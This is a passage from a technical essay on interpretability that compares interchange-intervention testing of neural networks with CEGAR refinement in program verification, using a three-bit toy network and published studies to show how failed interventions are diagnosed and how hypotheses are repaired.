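In verification, *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) uses abstract programs that map each input state to a set of output states. An abstract program is a sound over-approximation if the real program's outcome always lies in that set. Beckers (2024) introduces a corresponding idea for causal models in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allowing their rules to have several possible results. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), each rule returns a non-empty set, and a run is possible if every variable's value belongs to the set its rule returns.

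For an interchange intervention, let X be the high-level variable aligned with the site Π, and let Z stand for any other variables that determine the output. As before, b is the base, s is the source, N is the network and τ is the translation into high-level terms. The new rule is

F(x, z) = { τ( N[Π ← Π(s)](b) ) : X(τ(s)) = x and Z(τ(b)) = z }.

To compute it, the researcher takes every source for which the high-level model gives X the value x and every base for which it gives Z the value z, performs the intervention on each pair, and collects the outputs. These include the outputs of the network's ordinary runs, since the source can be the same as the base. If every output in the relevant sets satisfies a property, the network satisfies that property on all of these runs.

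For the three-bit network, the result depends heavily on the choice of variables:

| High-level variables | Possible outputs | What the model proves about the output |
|---|---|---|
| y at the site | F(0) = {0, 1}; F(1) = {0, 1} | Nothing |
| o3 at the site | F(0) = {0, 1}; F(1) = {1} | It is 1 whenever o3 is 1 |
| o3 at the site, o4 elsewhere | F(0, 0) = {0}; F(0, 1) = F(1, 0) = F(1, 1) = {1} | Its exact value, given o3 and o4 |

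Failed interventions now appear as extra members. Under the deterministic rule y = o3, the source (0, 0, 0) should always make the network output 0. The network outputs 0 with the base (0, 0, 0) but 1 with the base (1, 1, 0), so F(0) contains both values. The set grows only if the original prediction is right for at least one pair. If the network gave the same unexpected output for every pair, the set would have a single member, and the researcher would need to correct the rule but not split anything.

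With these sets, the CEGAR loop works on the small example. Suppose the property is that the output is 0 whenever o2 and o3 are both 0. The model with o3 alone raises an alarm because F(0) contains 1. Replaying the two relevant inputs, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), through the network gives 0 for both, so the alarm is spurious.

The class o3 = 0 contains two kinds of state. Those with o4 = 0 are dead-end states, which the two inputs reach but which do not lead to an output of 1. The bad states, with o4 = 1, do lead to an output of 1, but the two inputs never reach them. Adding o4 to the model separates the two kinds, which is enough to prove the property.

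The sets also prevent the earlier false proof that the output never depends on o1, because the model with o3 alone now allows both outputs when o3 is 0. The researcher responds to the alarm by comparing (0, 1, 0) with (1, 1, 0) on the network, and this time the violation is real.

### What the sets cost

A set-valued model can be sound but uninformative. The model with y at the site allows either output in every case, so no intervention could contradict it. The deterministic version predicted a single output each time and was right 81.25% of the time. Researchers would therefore have to judge a set-valued model by the size of its sets as well as its soundness.

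The sets also don't record how often each outcome occurs. An outcome that occurs once in a million interventions enlarges a set as much as one that occurs half the time. Li and colleagues avoid this problem when they look for groups of inputs on which a hypothesis holds. They accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs pass the test in both directions, so a few exceptions do not break up an otherwise consistent group. A set-valued rule that allowed exceptions would lose its guarantee.

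In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) keep the frequencies by using a distribution instead of a set. They start from the abstract invariance condition, which forbids two low-level values from sharing a high-level value if they have different downstream effects. In one of their examples, a data scientist groups two insurance plans as "cheap". Claims succeed 90% of the time under one plan and 10% under the other, so the effect of a cheap plan is ambiguous. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a violation of the condition as a sign that two functionally different values are in the same cluster, which would suggest splitting it.

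Xia and Bareinboim instead keep the group and treat "cheap" as a distribution over the two plans. Both plans are equally common in the example, so the average success rate is 50%. This is a useful estimate for a randomly chosen cheap plan, but neither plan has that success rate. To guarantee something about every cheap plan, the data scientist would have to keep the set of both rates.

The main difficulty is computing the sets. The three-bit network has only 64 pairs of inputs, but a language model has far too many to try them all. A set estimated from a sample may be missing some outcomes, and a model with a missing outcome can again hide a violation.

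In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) raise a closely related difficulty. If several activations share a high-level value, translating that value back gives a set of activations, and running the network on such sets may not be feasible in practice. Their method instead translates each high-level value into a single activation vector and requires the network and the interpretation to agree with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate that researchers can estimate from a random sample. This makes the test feasible, but the remaining errors can go in either direction. A one-sided guarantee would require a certificate, a mathematical proof that bounds the network's outputs for the whole class.

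## Reading a failed intervention: what it is evidence against

When a replay fails in CEGAR, the fault can only be in the abstraction, because the program runs the replay on the system itself and calculates exactly which states the system can reach. A failed interchange intervention is more ambiguous, because at least five faults can make the network and the high-level model disagree, and only two of them are in the high-level model.

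The table gives a suggested order of checks, put together from tests in several papers.

| Possible fault | Check | Cost of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network gets the task wrong | Run the base and the source without a swap | The analyst adds a variable to explain a slip, or writes off part of the real algorithm as noise |
| 2. The swap creates activations that the network never reaches by itself | Keep later activations within their usual ranges and see whether the output changes | The analyst repairs a hypothesis that was right, or excuses one that was wrong |
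| 3. The alignment points to the wrong place | Search elsewhere with the same kind of map, and score the result on new inputs | The analyst drops a good hypothesis, or protects a bad one indefinitely |
| 4. The high-level model lacks a distinction | Keep the base and vary the source within one high-level value | The analyst makes the model larger but no more accurate |
| 5. The high-level model lacks a variable | Keep the source and vary the base | The analyst keeps splitting values while the failures continue |

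The checks that leave the hypothesis unchanged come first. The last two checks mean little unless the swaps are sound and the site carries something relevant. Changing the alignment also changes which activations a swap creates, so the analyst has to look for unnatural activations again each time. A single failure can have several causes.

### Errors on the task

Like Mueller and colleagues, Li and colleagues discard inputs that the network answers wrongly. Li and colleagues lost almost no inputs this way, because their network, a version of GPT-2 small that they trained on the three-bit task, was right 99.7% of the time. On a task that the network often gets wrong, the same filter would discard much of the evidence.

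The discarded inputs can still be informative. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that follows the four-object algorithm almost perfectly. For one pair of different objects, the network enters the state it normally enters when two objects match, so it answers wrongly. An analyst could add this exception to the high-level model, and strictly speaking the network would then implement the amended model. On another reading, the network uses the simple algorithm but misrepresents this pair as a match, which also explains the wrong answer.

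Interchange interventions can help the analyst choose between the two. If activations from the misjudged pair, patched into runs on other inputs, have the same effect as activations from a real match, then the mistake happened before the intervention site and the rest of the algorithm is intact. The analyst can then leave the high-level model as it is.

### Activations the network never reaches

A CEGAR replay visits only states that the system can reach. An interchange intervention combines part of one run with the rest of another, so it can create a state that no input produces. This is partly the purpose of the test. In the carry example, the network has to work with the digits of 17 and 25 and a carry of 0, which never occur together. The test goes wrong if the later layers respond to this mixture with a computation they don't use in ordinary runs. It then resembles a replay that starts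 from a bad state, which has a transition to the next step but can't be reached along the path.

Such a computation can make a swap succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a toy network that has one input, x, and three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit tracks the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third carries the input to the output.

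Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The swap adds part of the first unit's difference to the second, changing the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced x, although the third unit, which carries x, still holds 1. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

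They looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a sentence mentions two people, one of them twice, and the model has to continue with the name that appeared only once. They used DAS to search two places in layer 8 for a single direction that carries the order of the two names. One was the MLP, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

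| What the swap replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the relevant later computation cannot read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps work. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, and swapping the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where no earlier layer's signal can bypass the swap, and checking the result by other means.

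Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the subtraction from the table's second row to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Lowering the second unit by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction also has no effect on the output. Without that part, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects a direction that does carry the signal. Wu and colleagues argue that such overlaps are a normal result of geometry, because inputs produce activations in only a small part of the space, and that part can overlap with directions that have no effect on later layers.

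Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Their own experiments often reach much higher values, such as 85% on a reasoning task. The preference measure can show a large effect even when no answer changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half, but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues also ran a second experiment, on factual recall, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to return the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

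The reply shows that the subtraction doesn't work as a general test, but the result for the whole MLP doesn't depend on it. The IOI experiment also avoids the single-pair problem, because Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates. They concede that in the toy network a rotation makes the "illusory" direction act as the genuine one. They also concede that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, though they consider such cancellation unlikely to be common in real models. By the usual standard of IIA, however, the MLP direction would not have misled anyone. The risk of being misled is greater if an unnatural pathway can produce a high score.

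In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later examined how often swaps leave the natural range and whether this matters. In their geometric argument, the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a point at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of a point at the top, (0, r), gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found the effect in real models with three common methods, including DAS.

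Pushing activations outside their natural range can cause a failure that has nothing to do with the hypothesis, though it is often harmless, for instance when later layers ignore the difference. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, an intervention adds the average difference between two classes to the activations of an input. The output changes to class A, as intended, but only because the intervention activates a hidden unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. This unit also moves the network closer to class C, so a context signal above 0.75 now changes the output to C, whereas in ordinary runs the signal could not do so below 1. An analyst who added a variable to explain that failure would be modelling behaviour that the network never shows without intervention.

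Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test with known answers by planting extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, but some interventions activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

How far a swap moved the activations from their natural range was a poor indicator of false success. On a gendered-pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting false successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. False successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the real mechanism often needs a larger one.

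The proposed test repeats the intervention while holding each neuron after the swap within the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of those cases, but remained at chance in one.

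DAS is especially likely to succeed through unnatural activity because it searches for whatever makes the swap succeed. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes went through the planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural later activity cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

The problem looked rare in the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this version's successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to rely on such neurons. These figures are weak evidence about how often interventions rely on unnatural combinations of ordinary values, because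 the same check detected at most 2.6% of those combinations when Liu and Chen planted them.

An analyst can run the same test on a failed intervention. If the network gives the predicted output when its later neurons are kept within their usual ranges, the swap is more likely than the hypothesis to be at fault, and there is no reason yet to change the hypothesis. This conclusion is uncertain because later layers may compensate for the restriction and the ranges come from a sample of prompts. A CEGAR replay avoids both problems. It also tracks complete states, so it cannot count an unreachable combination of values as reachable just because each value is ordinary on its own.

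### Blaming the alignment

In CEGAR, the function h determines the abstract model's transitions, so changing h changes the model's predictions. Adjusting h therefore cannot make a failed prediction pass. An interpretability researcher, by contrast, can keep the high-level model unchanged and look for another alignment under which it passes. This is sometimes the right response. In the small AND network, for example, the hypothesis was correct and the swaps failed only because the alignment ignored a rotation.

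Without limits, however, the search can always succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let the alignment transform each layer's activations with any invertible function, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, as far as interchange interventions can show, under five assumptions:

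- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so it keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network's neurons can be grouped so that their order of computation matches the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

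Roughly, the second assumption gives the alignment access to all the information about the inputs in the swap, and the third ensures that some activation always produces the answer the algorithm predicts. A sufficiently complicated alignment can therefore do the algorithm's work itself by mapping that information to the right activation. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. They argue that the assumptions are reasonable in practice, and prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the second if one ignores rounding.

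The theorem establishes only that such an alignment exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the linear rotation in DAS with a non-linear map, an invertible neural network. On the four-object task, IIA with a linear map dropped sharply in the third layer of a small network, which would normally suggest that the variables are harder to find there. The drop disappeared with the non-linear map. The most complex map also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

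Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for the IOI task, which only the two largest learned. The non-linear map still reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. However, when they tested the hypothesis that the four-object network stores the first object's identity, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. They suspect their non-linear map was too small.

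An analyst who is free to choose any alignment can therefore respond to every failed intervention with a new alignment and never reach the step of refining the hypothesis. A milder version of this problem can occur even when the search is limited to linear alignments. For Li and colleagues' output-only hypothesis, DAS also found a near-perfect alignment at the final output position. Moving the alignment there would have ended the failures but taught the researchers nothing about how the network reaches its answer.

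An analyst can limit the search by allowing only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers had trained small recurrent networks that store symbols in this way. If a network does so, an analyst who allows only linear maps may reject a correct hypothesis, but if the analyst allows any map, no hypothesis can fail. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

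Linear maps can also connect features that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an English language model. The neuron registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along the combined direction then makes "the woman" take "are" and "the man" take "is", as if the verb depended on gender. Unlike the dormant unit in the toy network, the verb direction is active in ordinary runs. Experiments using DAS with linear maps found such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

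Testing on new inputs gives some protection. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing on the IOI task, the non-linear map failed to generalise and IIA was low. Wu and colleagues also insist on training DAS with many examples and testing it on others. But generalisation is not proof, since the non-linear maps did well on unseen examples that used the same names, and the imaginary gender neuron would work for any new sentence in which it registers the subject's gender.

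*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards that reduce the problem but do not remove it. Researchers can require that the groups of low-level variables do not overlap, penalise maps that omit a causal influence, and intervene on several variables at once to expose interactions that single swaps miss.

An analyst can fix the permitted kind of map before looking at any failures, then choose an alignment on one set of inputs and test it on another with new names and wording. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the success comes from the map. If the search finds a site that beats the baseline but some failures remain, the most likely cause is an error in the high-level model.

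### A missing distinction or a missing variable

Two comparisons help distinguish the last two faults. The first uses one base with several sources that share the same high-level value. If the outputs differ, the hypothesis has grouped together activations that affect the network's output differently. The second uses one source with several bases that should give the same result. If the outputs differ, something outside the site affects the output, and the high-level model has no variable for it.

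In the three-bit example, both comparisons show a fault as long as the analyst aligns y with the o3 site. In the first, with base (0, 0, 0), the source (1, 1, 0) gives a different output from the other sources with y = 1. In the second, with source (0, 0, 0), the bases (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) both have y = 1 but give outputs 0 and 1.

If the analyst relabels the site as o3, there is no longer a problem in the first comparison, because sources with the same o3 always have the same effect on a given base. The second comparison still gives 0 and 1, because the two bases differ in o4. The remaining fault is a missing variable. Splitting the values at the site further could not repair it, since both runs use the same source.

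On a real task, the analyst doesn't know in advance which inputs to compare. Li and colleagues group the inputs on which a hypothesis holds, then train a classifier to predict a new input's group. In the three-bit task, a classifier that used the three input bits and another that used features of the network's activations could both predict the group, and they mostly agreed. The failures were therefore systematic and depended on whether o4 was 0 or 1. If no classifier can predict the failures, the analyst has little basis for adding anything to the high-level model and should first return to the earlier checks.

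## Changing the hypothesis: splitting values, adding variables, narrowing the domain

Once the checks have ruled out a fault in the network, the swap or the alignment, the fault is in the high-level model. The analyst can then split one value of a high-level variable into two, add a variable, or narrow the domain, which is the set of inputs the hypothesis covers.

Splitting values and adding variables undo steps taken in forming the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is equivalent to three operations on the network's variables: leaving some out, merging others into groups, and merging the values that each group can take. Splitting a value separates values that were merged. Adding a variable restores something the hypothesis left out or divides a group in two. Narrowing the domain withdraws the claim for some inputs without restoring any detail.

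Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small causal model that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes the sum x1 + x2 and the differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, replaces any negative difference with 0, and outputs half the total of the three quantities. For 5 and 3, the quantities are 8, 2 and 0, so the output is 5. They leave out the sum, merge the two differences into one variable, and reduce its values to a flag that records which number is larger. The high-level model uses the flag to pick one of the two numbers.

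This model gives the right answer for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the original. But interchange interventions show that it merges too many values. With (5, 3) as the base and (4, 2) as the source, the swapped-in differences are 2 and 0, so the output is (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5, as the high-level model predicts. The source (7, 1) has the same flag, but its differences are 6 and 0, so the output is (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7, which is neither of the base's numbers. To repair the model, the analyst has to split the flag's values by the size of the difference.

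### Choosing a repair

The two comparisons that tell a missing distinction from a missing variable also show which repair to try:

1. If sources with the same high-level value have different effects on one base, split that value so that sources with different effects fall into different groups.
2. If one source gives outputs that vary with the base in a way the model does not predict, add a variable that distinguishes the bases. The model may already predict some changes, because its other variables take their values from the base.
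3. If neither comparison leads to a compact repair, limit the inputs for which the hypothesis makes a claim.

A repair is compact if a short rule determines which group an input belongs to, including inputs the analyst has not tested. Splitting the flag in the last example creates many values, but one number, the size of the difference, determines which value each input gets.

Geiger and colleagues connect these operations with two ideas from the philosophy of causation. A cause is stable if it has the same effect under different background conditions, which the analyst checks by varying the base. A cause is proportional to its effect if its description has the right level of detail. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a target's crimson colour made the bird peck is too specific, because the bird would also have pecked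 at scarlet.

A split can add too much detail in the same way. In the example of the larger number, the sources (4, 2) and (2, 4) have opposite flags, but both make the network output 5 on the base (5, 3). Only the size of the difference matters, not which number is larger. After a split, the analyst should therefore merge any values that have the same effect on every base.

### Repairing the three-bit hypothesis

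In the three-bit example, the network computes o4 OR o3, where o4 is o1 AND o2. The hypothesis places y at a site that carries only o3, and 12 of the 64 swaps fail. The failures fall into two groups of six, each 9.375% of all pairs.

In six of them, o4 is 1 in the source and 0 in the base. The source is always (1, 1, 0), which doesn't have the effect that the other sources with y = 1 have, so the analyst should split the value "output true" by o3.

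In the other six, o4 is 0 in the source and 1 in the base. The hypothesis needs o4 as a new variable. Splitting the value "output false" would not help, because its three sources all have the same effect on any given base.

The table shows what each repair does alone and in combination.

| High-level model | Predicted output after the swap | Failed pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| y at the site | y(source) | 12 | 81.25% |
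| "Output true" split by o3 | o3(source) | 8 | 87.5% |
| o4 added, no split | o4(base) OR y(source) | 6 | 90.625% |
| Both repairs | o4(base) OR o3(source) | 0 | 100% |

The split alone removes six failures but causes two new ones. It gives the source (1, 1, 0) its own value. With that source, the network outputs 0 for six bases and 1 for the other two, but without o4 the model has to predict the same output for all eight. The best choice is 0, which is wrong for the bases (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). When base and source are both (1, 1, 0), the swap changes nothing, so the model now also gets an ordinary input wrong. An analyst who insists that every change preserve the right answers on ordinary inputs would have to add o4 first.

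After both repairs, the site has three values: "false", "true with o3" and "true without o3". "False" and "true without o3" now have the same effect, since both make the network output o4(base). Merging them leaves two values, o3 = 0 and o3 = 1, and the model becomes y = o4 OR o3, which predicts every swap. CEGAR only splits values, so it would have stopped at three.

The new variable also needs its own site. If the network computes o4, swapping activations at that site should produce o4(source) OR o3(base), which gives the analyst another 64 pairs to test. Until some site passes this test, the analyst can use o4 to sort inputs but has not shown that the network computes it.

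### Narrowing the domain

The analyst could instead keep y at the site but limit the claim to inputs with o4 = 0. All 36 swaps among the six such inputs succeed because y equals o3 whenever o4 is 0. The four swaps among the two inputs with o4 = 1 also succeed, since the answer is always 1. All 12 failures are among the 24 swaps between the two groups.

The narrowed hypothesis is true, but it leaves out a quarter of the inputs and the fact that the network combines o3 with something else. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) measures this loss by defining a hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs to which it assigns a model with some internal structure. The remaining inputs get a trivial model, which doesn't describe the steps between input and output. For example, in a task that adds three numbers, the trivial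 model has a single intermediate variable that holds the whole sum.

An analyst can always raise IIA by assigning more inputs to the trivial model. Assigning every input to it gives perfect IIA but zero strength, so each measure is informative only alongside the other.

Pîslar and colleagues recover some strength by using different models for different regions of the input space. For the addition task, a combined hypothesis might be that the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and follows the trivial model for larger X. They tried such combinations on a version of GPT-2 small trained to evaluate short logical expressions, a task with only 64 possible inputs. At perfect IIA, one combination of two models covered 88% of the inputs, while neither model alone covered half.

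Their algorithm builds each region from inputs on which the swaps succeeded, so high IIA inside a region partly results from that selection. Each region is also just a list of inputs, so on a task with too many inputs to test, the analyst would still need a rule for deciding where a new input belongs.

CEGAR has no counterpart to narrowing the domain, because an abstract model that left out some of the system's executions would no longer be an over-approximation.

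### Why the failures do not determine one split

A CEGAR replay classifies each concrete state in the abstract failure state separately, as dead-end, bad or irrelevant, whereas a swap succeeds or fails for a pair of inputs. The analyst might still hope to sort the inputs into groups in which every pair swaps cleanly, meaning that the swap succeeds in both directions. The inputs would fall into such groups automatically if clean swapping were transitive, so that whenever A swaps cleanly with B and B with C, A also swaps cleanly with C.

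It is not transitive. Keep y at the site, and describe three inputs by their values of (o4, o3):

- (1, 1) and (0, 1) swap cleanly. Both have y = 1, and the network outputs 1 in either direction.
- (0, 1) and (0, 0) swap cleanly. The network outputs the source's answer in either direction.
- (1, 1) and (0, 0) do not. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the hypothesis predicts 0, but the base's o4 keeps the output at 1.

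Li and colleagues therefore treat the inputs as points in a graph and join two points if they swap cleanly. A region where the hypothesis holds without exception is a clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another. Cliques can overlap. Here, (0, 1) belongs to one clique with (1, 1) and another with (0, 0), so the analyst has to choose between them. If clean swapping were transitive, the inputs would fall into separate equivalence classes and this choice would not arise.

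Suppose the analyst has tested every input except (1, 1, 0). The seven tested inputs include one of type (1, 1), three of type (0, 1) and three of type (0, 0). The analyst wants to divide them into two cliques. The (1, 1) input has to be in one and the (0, 0) inputs in the other, but each of the three (0, 1) inputs can go in either, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to divide the inputs. The evidence so far fits all eight equally well. One of them groups the inputs by o3 and another by o4, while the other six have no such simple description.

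The missing input, (1, 1, 0), swaps cleanly only with (1, 1, 1), so these two must form one clique and the remaining six inputs must form the other. Of the eight divisions, only the one based on o4 fits this grouping.

Clarke and colleagues note a similar problem in their clique-based proof that finding the coarsest refinement is NP-hard. Compatibility between columns is not transitive in that proof. A column with an irrelevant state in some row may be able to merge with a column that has a dead-end state there, and also with one that has a bad state there, but those two cannot merge with each other. In the seven-input example, the (0, 1) inputs correspond to the column with the irrelevant state.

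An unnecessarily fine split in CEGAR only wastes time and memory, but a poor choice of partition in interpretability may leave the analyst with a false explanation. This is because two partitions of the same size can imply conflicting claims about the network.

### Grouping states by their effects

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) introduced causal feature learning, a method that forms groups without overlaps. It searches raw measurements such as pixels for the features that cause some behaviour. Two images belong to the same class if showing either one gives the behaviour the same probability. Equality is transitive, so every image belongs to exactly one class.

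The probabilities have to come from manipulated images. In one of their examples, a horizontal bar in an image makes a behaviour more likely. A vertical bar predicts the behaviour equally well, but only because the hidden factor that puts it in the image also makes the behaviour more likely. Adding a vertical bar by hand has no effect on the behaviour. Sorting the images by what they predict would therefore separate those with a vertical bar from those without, while sorting them by their effects keeps the two together.

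Chalupka and colleagues prove that in almost all cases, each causal class consists of one or more whole predictive classes. An experimenter can therefore first sort the images by prediction, then manipulate one image from each class and merge the classes that have the same effect.

In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) extended the method to group causes and effects at the same time. The result, which they call the fundamental causal partition, is the coarsest grouping that keeps all the information about what causes what. They tested the method on 100 simulated neurons presented with 10,000 images of bars. Some of the neurons did not respond to the images and fell into a shared rhythm half the time. Grouping the recordings by appearance would have split every true class in two because of this rhythm, but grouping them by their causes avoided the split.

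An analyst who clusters activations by similarity runs the same risk of splitting a value along a difference that the rest of the network ignores. The alternative is to group them by what they do when swapped in. For the three-bit network, let the analyst fill in a table of the outputs of all 64 swaps, with one row for each source and one column for each base. The rows follow only two patterns:

- Sources with o3 = 1 give 1 with every base.
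- Sources with o3 = 0 give 1 with the two bases that have o4 = 1, and 0 with the other six.

Grouping identical rows therefore yields o3. The columns also follow two patterns, because bases with o4 = 1 always give 1 and the others give o3(source), so grouping identical columns yields o4. The analyst obtains both variables of the repaired model without proposing a hypothesis or examining a failure.

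The method is harder to apply to a real network. A full table for a thousand inputs requires a million swaps, and one stray output puts two sources in different groups. If the analyst treats nearly identical rows as the same, the relation again stops being transitive, because A can be close to B and B to C without A being close to C. The proofs also assume finitely many states, whereas activations vary continuously. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the method to continuous data. Even with a perfect grouping of activations, the analyst still has to work out what each group stands for.

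### Testing a repair on new pairs

An analyst can repair any hypothesis by listing its failures as exceptions. This ad hoc repair fits every tested pair but gives no reason to expect success on others. A principled repair also predicts the outcomes of pairs the analyst did not use to make it.

The seven-input case shows the difference. Without (1, 1, 0) there are 49 pairs, and only three of them fail. All three have (1, 1, 1) as the base. At least three repairs fit all 49 pairs, and the analyst can compare them on the 15 pairs that involve the missing input:

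| Repair | Predicted output after the swap | Failures on the 15 new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Make an exception for the base (1, 1, 1) | 1 for that base, otherwise y(source) | 9 |
| Add o4 and keep y at the site | o4(base) OR y(source) | 6 |
| Add o4 and put o3 at the site | o4(base) OR o3(source) | 0 |

The analyst can decide with one pair instead of all 15. With base (0, 0, 0) and source (1, 1, 0), the first two repairs predict 1 and the third predicts 0. The network outputs 0, which rules out the first two. Only six of the 64 possible pairs would rule out both, so a randomly chosen pair probably would not.

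*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for choosing such tests. It starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the existing observations. At each step, it runs an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results, then discards those that predicted wrongly. It stops when no permitted intervention would distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true model was in the original set, every remaining candidate agrees with it on all permitted interventions, so the analyst can use any of them.

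The procedure was tested on networks that classify pictures of coloured digits. In the training pictures, ink colour correlated with the size of the digit, so a network could use either shape or colour and still classify every picture correctly. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to identify which features a network was using.

The guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues examined networks that bypass a unit on which every candidate relies. For interventions on that unit, the procedure could certify a wrong model without warning, though 20 further interventions chosen at random refuted 69% of these certificates. An analyst's candidates may all be wrong too, so following the chosen tests with random ones is worthwhile.

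Testing random pairs is also the simplest way to get a fair score. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that interpretability researchers often use early results to look for more failures like those they have found. This is a good way to find errors, but it distorts the average failure rate. Suppose an analyst of the original three-bit hypothesis draws half the tests from all 64 pairs and half from the 12 known failures. The hypothesis will seem to fail about 59% of the time, when the true rate is 18.75%. Asiaee's correction gives less weight to oversampled pairs. Each known failure then counts as about 0.32 of a failure, which brings the expected estimate back to 18.75%.

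Deciding when to stop testing based on the score so far causes a similar problem. According to a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 random pairs are enough to estimate IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, if the analyst fixes the number in advance. If the analyst checks the score after every pair and can stop at any time, the simplest valid bound after 738 pairs is about 11 points either way. A more elaborate method that adapts to variation in the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

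IIA depends on which pairs the analyst tests, so narrowing the domain also changes what the score measures. The 100% for three-bit inputs with o4 = 0 and the original 81.25% are computed on different sets of pairs, so the higher score does not mean that the analyst has learned more about how the network computes y.

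## Repairs carried out on language models

An analyst working with three ideal bits can run every swap and knows in advance what the network computes, but neither is true with trained language models. The closest thing to a working refinement loop for such models is Li and colleagues' procedure, which they tried on a logic task, retrieving names from a list, and facts about cities.

### Sorting the inputs

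The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
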